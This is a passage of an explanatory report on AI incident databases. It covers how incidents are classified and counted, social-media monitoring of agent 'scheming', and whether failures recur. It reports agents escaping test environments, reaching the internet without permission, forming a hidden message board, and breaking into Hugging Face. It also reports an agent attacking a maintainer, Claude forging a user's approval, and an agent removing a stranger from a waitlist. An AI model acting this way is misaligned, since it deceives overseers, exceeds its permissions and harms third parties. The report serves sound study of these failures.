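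Confidentiality also protects information that attackers could use. A developer that discovers how an agent got out of its test environment can privately warn other developers while some of them still have the same weakness. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks such as tampering with a model or cloning someone's voice.

The main objection to secrecy is that it can protect the company at the expense of the people the company harmed. Hugging Face and the maintainer of the GitHub project that Mythos 5 attacked needed to know what had happened. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the company's account. Wijk and colleagues contradicted OpenAI about the agents' main motive only because they could examine the evidence and publish their findings.

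Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an unsigned report could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Readers would probably identify OpenAI from a report that 1,200 agents had built a message board, even if the report didn't name the company. Aviation's system also mainly protects individuals, while a scheme for AI companies might protect the organisations that decided how much to spend on safety.

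Researchers would learn little from confidential reports about how often things go wrong. NASA warns that the aviation reports it collects cannot be used to estimate the total number of events, because people choose whether to send them. A rise in reports could mean that flying had become more dangerous or that more pilots trusted the system.

The two approaches can work together, as they do in aviation, which combines confidential reports with compulsory reporting and public investigations of accidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and a channel for the public. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a national US database where companies could report incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database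 Gains Support* (2025).

A reasonable rule would allow confidential reports when a failure stayed inside the company and require prompt disclosure when it reached someone outside. The May 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents used a message board, would have been hard to classify because the agents had also reached the internet without permission. OpenAI might have reported it confidentially if it knew of no outside victim. Even then, a regulator or another developer could have asked, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, why the tests were continuing.

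## How incidents are classified and what the counts show

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, and made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about US$25 million. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had worked from public footage of real staff. They described the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

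The fraud was plainly misuse, but comparing it with a thousand other incidents requires a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories that applies to all of them. Several taxonomies are in use, each designed to answer a different question.

### Four ways to label a fraud and a car crash

The taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, mainly describes the harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists its fields, which include the type and severity of the harm, whether the incident was a near miss, and whether the system acted as the people responsible for it expected. Two people label each incident independently, and others review their work. This process is careful but slow, and the edition covers only about 100 incidents.

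A second taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), is meant to identify the technical cause of an incident. It records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong. News reports often lack these details, so annotators can add a confidence level and quote the text they relied on.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the other two, a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains both. The causal taxonomy classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven broad areas, such as discrimination or malicious use, and more than 20 narrower ones.

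The table applies the four taxonomies to the Arup fraud and to the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The labels follow the published definitions but are illustrative, and the databases may have chosen others.

| Taxonomy | Arup fraud | Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Financial harm, moderate, deliberate | Physical harm, severe, accident |
| GMF | Imitating people; deepfake video and audio; no technical failure | Driving; sensors and image recognition; software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk |
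| MIT causal | Human, intentional, after release | AI, unintentional, after release |
| MIT domain | Malicious actors: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | AI system safety: lack of capability or robustness |

GMF is useful for the crash but less so for the fraud, because the deepfake tool worked. The causal taxonomy describes the fraud well, but for the crash it requires a choice between the car and the people as the cause, when investigators blamed the safety driver and the company's poor supervision. Its "after release" label may also not fit a test car.

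MIT's causal labels come closest to the four classes used for the cases above. Intentional harm by a human is misuse, and unintentional harm by an AI system is usually a mistake. Intentional harm by an AI system roughly matches misalignment. Structural harm fits poorly because the labels assign each harm to one responsible party. The flash crash of 2010, for example, would have to go under "other" or be blamed on the company that sold the futures.

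Few incidents have all these labels. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that nearly every record in the AI Incident Database has a title, a date and the names of those involved, but that the taxonomy fields are optional and filled in inconsistently. Counts of incidents by technical cause therefore include only the incidents that someone has labelled.

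### Ten incidents, two experts and eight models

MIT's AI Incident Tracker avoids this gap by having a language model label every incident in the database. The model reads the reports, assigns the MIT categories and a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and rates the severity of each type of harm. In early spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points.

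MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test. Two experts independently labelled ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer for each. Eight language models labelled the same ten.

The researchers measured agreement on ordered scales with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

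The two experts' agreement with each other scored only 0.31 on the severity of harm, conventionally considered "fair", and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels, considered "moderate". Several models matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on severity, domain and cause, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five sets of labels. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when it repeated a task, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

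This result is tentative because the test covered only ten incidents, and on some of the taxonomies a single changed label moves the score by ten percentage points. The researchers also developed the clearer instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. They plan a larger study with some incidents held back.

The comparison also favours the models because it compares a model's agreement with the experts' joint answer to the experts' agreement with each other. Suppose two experts agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four by discussion, choosing each expert's answer twice. Each expert then agrees with the joint answer on eight incidents. A model that agrees with it on seven beats the "human baseline" of six but does worse than either expert.

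The test still gives some idea of which of the tracker's trends to trust. Every model did well on the causal labels, so the tracker can probably distinguish a deliberate scam from a malfunction. Its severity ratings are much weaker evidence, because two experts who read the same reports often disagreed about severity, and a model is unlikely to resolve those disagreements from a few news articles.

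### From 487 to 14,530

The totals of the main collections differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

| Collection | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry, 2026 | 487 | Events, campaigns and vulnerabilities involving agents |
| AI Incident Database, March 2026 | 1,366 | Incidents |
| AI Incident Database, March 2026 | 5,499 | Reports about those incidents |
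| AIAAIC, 2026 | Over 4,500 | Reports |
| OECD monitor, 2026 | 14,530 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

Krawczyk and colleagues took the two March figures for the AI Incident Database from MIT's tracker. The AIAAIC figure comes from *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a project that collects news about AI risks in several languages. The AI Incident Database has grown since March. In late September, its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* displayed an incident numbered 1697, though the total may be lower if editors have merged or withdrawn some.

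Totals from AI incident databases are easy to confuse because they count different things. Globaia's *Already Happening*, a web page about AI harms, lists "over fourteen thousand" entries in the OECD's monitor, "over 5,000" in the AI Incident Database and more than 1,700 in MIT's AI Risk Repository. The first figure includes hazards as well as incidents, the second is a count of reports, and the third is a count of risks that researchers have described, whether or not they happened. These figures make the AI Incident Database look about a third as large as the OECD's monitor, but it is less than a sixth as large when both totals include only incidents.

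Differences in the unit counted do not fully explain such a wide gap. The OECD's monitor also sorts the news automatically, and its four-day limit on adding articles may cause it to count one long story as several events.

The OECD monitor also includes events that few people would call incidents. One entry concerns the bank Barclays, which used more AI and cut its workforce by 5%. The monitor's automated explanation classes the job losses as harm to a community. Another entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is about a news story that gave a count of more than 300 other incidents. The monitor counts this entry as one incident, so its total is slightly too high if it already lists the others and far too low if it doesn't.

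None of these totals is an estimate of how many AI incidents have happened. A collection can have a larger total because it missed fewer incidents or because its criteria for including them were broader.

### How a count can double while the harm stays the same

The number of recorded incidents has risen quickly. The 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, reported 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more incidents were recorded in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

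Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. Suppose criminals carry out 2,000 voice-cloning scams in each of two years. Newspapers cover 2% of them in the first year and 4% in the second, and every covered scam reaches the database. People also use voice-cloning tools twice as much in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
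| Uses of voice-cloning tools | 10 million | 20 million |
| Scams | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that newspapers cover | 2% | 4% |
| Incidents in the database | 40 | 80 |
| Scams per million uses | 200 | 100 |

The number of incidents in the database has doubled, but the number of victims has not changed and the risk per use has halved. The number of victims shows whether AI is doing more harm, and the risk per use shows whether the tools are becoming safer, but the database provides only the incident count.

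Late entries distort the trend in the other direction, making growth look slower than it was. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps adding incidents to past years. The latest year is therefore always less complete than earlier ones.

Both problems appear in the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Fewer than 60 of these incidents are dated to those months, and two are dated January 2020. Fifteen, or a tenth of the total, concern Kosovo, which has about one in 5,000 of the world's people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated media around the country's election prompted him to look at local coverage and work backwards through earlier cases.

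His search greatly affects the totals by theme. Of the batch's 25 entries on political and civic influence, 14 come from Kosovo. Without them, the category would be smaller than the one for errors in legal and other formal records. An editor who searches a country's local press finds incidents, and the same would probably happen in many other countries. That explains the figures better than a surge in political manipulation or an extraordinary problem in Kosovo.

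Some of the growth is probably real, because greater press interest in AI alone should have raised the counts for every kind of incident at a similar pace. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, while those involving discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Deepfake tools also became much better and easier to use over this period, which is a separate reason to expect more scams. But the uneven growth could partly reflect changes in what journalists cover, since a tenth wrongful arrest from face recognition gets less coverage than the first.

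Mylius and others are working on ways to interpret the data using techniques from disease surveillance, according to Booth. Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because a rise in recorded cases can come from more illness or more testing.

### The usual entry is a scam or a fake

About half of the May to July batch involves misuse of synthetic media, including fraud, political manipulation and sexual images. Scams and impersonation are the largest group, with 27 entries. In one, scammers used an AI-generated image of a couple's missing puppy to ask for a vet's fee. In another, a woman in Ontario lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast. Arup's loss in the best-known deepfake fraud was more than a thousand times larger, so it is a poor guide to the usual loss.

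MIT's tracker shows the same shift over a longer period. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused intentionally. The share caused by systems that lacked capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents.

That last trend doesn't mean AI systems fail less often. If malfunctions account for 40 of 100 incidents one year and 60 of 300 a few years later, their share has halved but their number has risen by half.

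Many fraud entries also contain little information about the technology. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Victims know they saw an advertisement on Facebook but not which tool made the video, so the database can list Meta but not the tool's developer. Rankings of companies by number of incidents therefore favour developers whose products leave no visible trace.

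Election impersonation is a smaller group, and its harm can be hard to measure, as in the best-known American case. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted about a month later that he was responsible. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, whose campaign denied knowing about the call.

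Biden won the primary easily, even though his name was not on the ballot and supporters had to write it in, so the call is unlikely to have changed the result. Some people may have stayed at home because of it, but nobody has measured how many. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone calls, fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

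The database would count the call as one incident whether it kept nobody or a thousand people from voting. It would also count the puppy scam and the Arup fraud as one incident each, regardless of how much harm they did.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Misaligned agents rarely make the news unless they do something dramatic, but a programmer may well post a screenshot when an agent quietly deletes their files. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, collects such posts from X.

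Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method and its first five months of results. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that is either covert or misaligned. The work had four steps:

1. They collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
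2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score out of nine. A post needed at least five to count, which meant clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour that a mundane explanation would fit less well. That left 895 posts.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, removed experiments and ended up with 698 incidents.

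The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In another case, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, then claimed the user had sent it. An agent built on the Chinese model Kimi pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was limited or easy to repair.

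The total depends heavily on the threshold.

| Minimum score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly five, a level that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. A slightly stricter rule would have produced a much lower figure. The researchers checked the model's scores against those of two human experts on 52 posts. Agreement between the model's scores and the experts' joint score (0.77) was somewhat higher than agreement between the two experts (0.70). But the researchers had chosen many of those posts as examples of particular behaviours, and borderline cases are probably harder to score.

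Some of the cases also look more like mistakes than scheming. When a user asked Google's Antigravity, a programming agent, to clear a cache, it misread the instruction and deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. The loss was serious, but on this account the agent was trying to do what he asked.

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, almost five times as many. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not explain the increase. This is a better check than the news-based databases have, but it does not account for the number of people using agents. If that also grew fivefold, each agent may have been no more likely to misbehave than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use may be part of the explanation.

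In August 2026 the Observatory reported more than 300 incidents for July, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 for the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas described one case in which an agent tried to get its user into a gym class in Australia by removing another member from the waiting list. The agent later apologised but could not put the person back on the list.

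The July figure is about the same as the 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, so it does not show rapid growth since then. If the Observatory used the same rule throughout, the count must have fallen after March and then recovered. These swings may reflect the release of a popular agent, or a story that gets people posting, as much as any change in how the models behave.

The sample has other biases. Most of the people who post these cases are software developers, so the Observatory receives many reports of deleted databases but few about agents in hospitals or banks. Users may fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour, and they cannot report a deception they never noticed. The rule against experiments would also exclude the break-in at Hugging Face if applied strictly, because OpenAI's agents were being tested.

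The Observatory is still a useful addition to the other collections. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news favour novel or emotional stories with a measurable injury, and are too slow to help in an emergency. Posts on X can reveal a new kind of failure within minutes. They are good evidence that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, though they don't reliably show how often.

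### What the collections miss

The deadliest uses of AI may be among the most poorly recorded. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that staff sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

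If both of the officers' figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody outside the military can say how many of those people it attacked, or whether it would have attacked them without the system. The logs needed to answer these questions are secret, and the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not apply to purely military systems.

The batch of 148 entries includes a deadly US strike on a primary school in Iran on 28 February 2026. That entry's title describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly" implicated, so the role of AI is uncertain. In the next entry, the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly misattributed a genuine photograph of the graveyard after the strike to an unrelated disaster. An outsider can check the chatbots' error with a few searches, but not what the targeting system did. The totals don't weight entries by severity,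 so the strike counts the same as the entry about a missing puppy.

Countries with little press coverage, or with a press that editors cannot read, are also poorly represented. Atherton calls all reporting worldwide "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Automated collection may help, though it cannot recover incidents that nobody reported. Zhang and colleagues drew on 8.8 million Chinese-language articles from one archive, but they warn that many AI safety tools work much better in English than in languages with less data.

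Slow structural harm is missing from the databases because they mostly record events. Mylius told Booth that the erosion of privacy and rights is less obvious in any single incident but adds up to significant harm. The OECD's entry on Barclays captures a small part of such a process because the bank announced job cuts and a newspaper reported them. If a thousand firms each hired one fewer person because of AI, more people might lose out than at Barclays, and none of the collections would have an entry for it.

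## Whether recorded failures happen again

The idea behind the AI Incident Database, taken from aviation, is that people who know how something failed should be able to avoid repeating the failure. Three kinds of failure have been well known long enough to test this idea, and all three kept happening after they became news: chatbots turning abusive in public, lawyers citing court cases that an AI system invented, and police arresting the wrong person after a face recognition search.

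### Tay, Bing and Grok

| | Tay, March 2016 | Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it did | Posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter | Threatened a student and told a reporter to leave his wife | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X |
| Cause the company stated | A coordinated attack by some users exploited a weakness | Long conversations confused it, and it sometimes reflected the user's tone | An update brought back old instructions that made it echo extremist posts |
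| Time until the company acted | About 16 hours | Ten days | 16 hours |

Microsoft took Tay offline. It kept Bing's chatbot running but limited each conversation to five questions. xAI removed the instructions it blamed for Grok's posts.

Similar outcomes had different stated causes. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to. Blocking that function would not have prevented Bing's failures, which happened in long conversations. Grok's failures came from instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

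More generally, the three do share a cause. Each chatbot took its tone from the people around it, and its developer gave it a huge audience without finding out what hostile or persistent users could get it to say. Microsoft could have learned this from Tay. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) criticises the company for promising to learn, in its blog post about Tay, while explaining very little about what it would do differently.

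Microsoft did learn something, because its next chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion and ran for more than two years with much less trouble. But the company released Bing's chatbot while racing Google to put AI into search. About three months earlier, a user of a test version had complained on Microsoft's support forum about the chatbot's behaviour.

xAI had an even more recent warning. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. The antisemitic posts came less than eight weeks later, and the surge of sexual images followed that winter. Neither company needed a database to know about its own earlier failure. They probably lacked a strong enough reason to delay a release.

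### Invented court citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge in New York fined them a total of $5,000 in June 2023. The story was so widely reported that the programmer Willison (2025) expected it to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he later called naive.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, began collecting such cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts his total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The database lists court decisions, so it misses fabrications that nobody noticed. It also leaves out fake citations that did not come from AI, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

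Publicity did not help, partly because many of the people involved were not lawyers. About 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, according to an analysis by the company LawDistrict that Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises. Someone who goes to court only once is unlikely to have heard about a fine in New York.

Some lawyers who knew that AI could make things up still filed false citations. In December 2025 an Illinois court ordered a law firm to pay $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over false citations and quotations. The partner had published a warning about using AI without checking it, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, and another court had already sanctioned her over at least 12 invalid citations. She said she knew AI could make things up but had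 not understood that it could make up cases.

Other lawyers asked AI to do the checking. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a clerk for a Louisiana lawyer found invented quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

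Most penalties have been small. LawDistrict found a little over $1.15 million in recorded monetary sanctions. If these cover roughly the 1,100 US cases known by June 2026, the average is about $1,000 a case. An Oregon appeals court had set fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. At those rates, the fine for a brief with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations would have been at least $16,500. The court capped it at $10,000, which was still a record, according to Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*.

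Some courts became much harsher in 2026:

- In February a New York judge ruled against a company in a trademark case because its lawyer kept citing invented cases after warnings. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) says 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist, although the lawyer had put it through three rounds of AI review. In October the judge awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against him.
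- In March a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience resigned over invented quotations, according to the National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours*.
- In June a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about his use of AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026) extended the suspension to the immigration courts.
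- In November Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports.

The number of cases has also begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 for the fourth by late November, but that will rise as the quarter continues and he finds more decisions.

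Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the fall, though harsher penalties may also have contributed. The timing gives his view some support, because many decisions from 2026 probably concern filings made before the toughest penalties. The Oregon lawyer, for example, filed his brief in November 2024, and the court fined him about 16 months later. Separate figures for lawyers and people representing themselves would help to settle the question. Only lawyers can lose their licence, so an equal fall in both groups would suggest that better models explain most of it.

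New AI models almost never invent academic references, according to an analysis of 20 models that has not been peer reviewed, reported in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. But legal research tools that look up real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

A failure can also become more common as the technology improves, because more people use it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were made up. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, thinks made-up references have increased since 2023 because more people use language models, including older ones.

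### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

A face recognition search compares a picture of an unknown person with a large collection of photographs and returns the most similar faces. If the collection covers ten million people and the software wrongly matches one person in a million, the search will return about ten innocent people who look like the culprit, whether or not the culprit is in the collection. If police then put one of them in a photo line-up, a witness may pick him because of the same resemblance, in which case the identification looks like separate evidence but adds little to the search result.

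In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo with a blurry image from the shop's camera. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording then picked him from a line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and his case made headlines that June.

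The same police force repeated the mistake despite the publicity. In February 2023, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, again after a facial recognition search and a line-up.

A legal settlement did more than publicity had. In June 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a face recognition search, or a search followed by a line-up, without independent evidence. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The rule addresses the step that failed in both cases, but it applies to only one of roughly 18,000 American police agencies.

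Two months after the settlement, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman, after an allegedly false match. Atherton lists his case among the entries added in 2026, along with that of Kimberlee Williams, who was arrested in Maryland in 2021. Both cases happened outside Detroit, and the Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence.

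Incident databases can show that a warning failed but almost never that it worked. Detroit's rule may have prevented some arrests, but if an officer gets a match, finds no other evidence and drops the suspect, no newspaper or database will report it. The same is true of a lawyer who reads about *Mata* and looks up every case before filing. A fairer test would compare wrongful arrests per thousand searches in cities with and without a rule like Detroit's, but wrongful arrests often take years to come to light and many police forces do not publish how often they search.

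### What organisations do after an incident

Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found official responses to very few. Editors had marked 163 articles as responses, but only five contained the kind the database was meant to collect, a public acknowledgement made by the developer or the organisation using the system on its own initiative. Those five had too little technical detail for other developers to learn much. Most of the rest reported what victims, parents or lawmakers had said, or quoted a company answering a journalist.

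The researchers conclude that incidents are no more likely to get a response when the organisation responsible is known. Incidents in which one organisation both built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because an unidentified company cannot respond, so the responses to those deepfakes came from other people. Those responses do show that the failure to identify a culprit can lead people to demand new laws. When fake nudes of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, parents, the school, the police and members of Congress all became involved.

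The response to an incident may also depend on how powerful the victim is. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft published a blog post after Tay harmed users, but began a formal inquiry within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation. They call this evidence tentative because it rests on a handful of cases. They also found only one response, from Detroit's police, among incidents in which a government had used a known developer's system and harmed the public.

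Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, used a language model to extract the measures that followed incidents from 9,705 news articles. The model found at least one measure in 6,893 articles and none in the rest (about 29%). The researchers then sorted the measures into 32 types, assigning 23,994 labels in all.

About 40% of the labels fell into types missing from an earlier list that MIT researchers had compiled from published safety frameworks. The new types include switching off a feature, lawsuits, fines, compensation and denying responsibility. They usefully correct a list based on what organisations ought to do. But the study never checks whether an incident happened again after a particular measure, so it does not answer the question in its title. It also counts articles, which gives a widely reported scandal more weight than an obscure one,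 and it treats a company's denial as a form of mitigation.

Records can be more useful for designing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry of agent incidents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker tries to trick the agent, but 92 of the registry's 487 records describe agents that failed without an attacker. A developer who relied on those tests alone would miss failures like the one in which Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. However, Kumar and colleagues say their registry cannot show how often agents fail or whether safeguards work.

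### What aviation can compel

After an air crash in the United States, federal investigators can demand documents and testimony and take possession of the wreckage. They can only recommend changes, but the aviation regulator can make a recommendation binding on every operator of that type of aircraft. If a regulator had similar power over police forces, the rule that Detroit accepted in 2024 could have applied to the officers who arrested Dillon.

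Official investigations also produce much better evidence than news reports. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, which identified 24 sources of risk, from the car's technology to the company's culture. This was possible because federal investigators had published so much detail. Most entries in AI incident databases have no comparable investigation to draw on.

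Even these powers do not always prevent a repeat. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the American regulator ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions for handling the fault. Less than five months later, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators worldwide then grounded the aircraft, and when the American regulator let it fly again in November 2020, it required new software and additional pilot training.

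The closest equivalent in AI is the regulation of cars, where the American regulator can order a recall. In December 2023, after a two-year investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their driver-assistance software. Four months later the regulator opened another investigation into whether the change had worked, because at least 20 cars with the new software had crashed.
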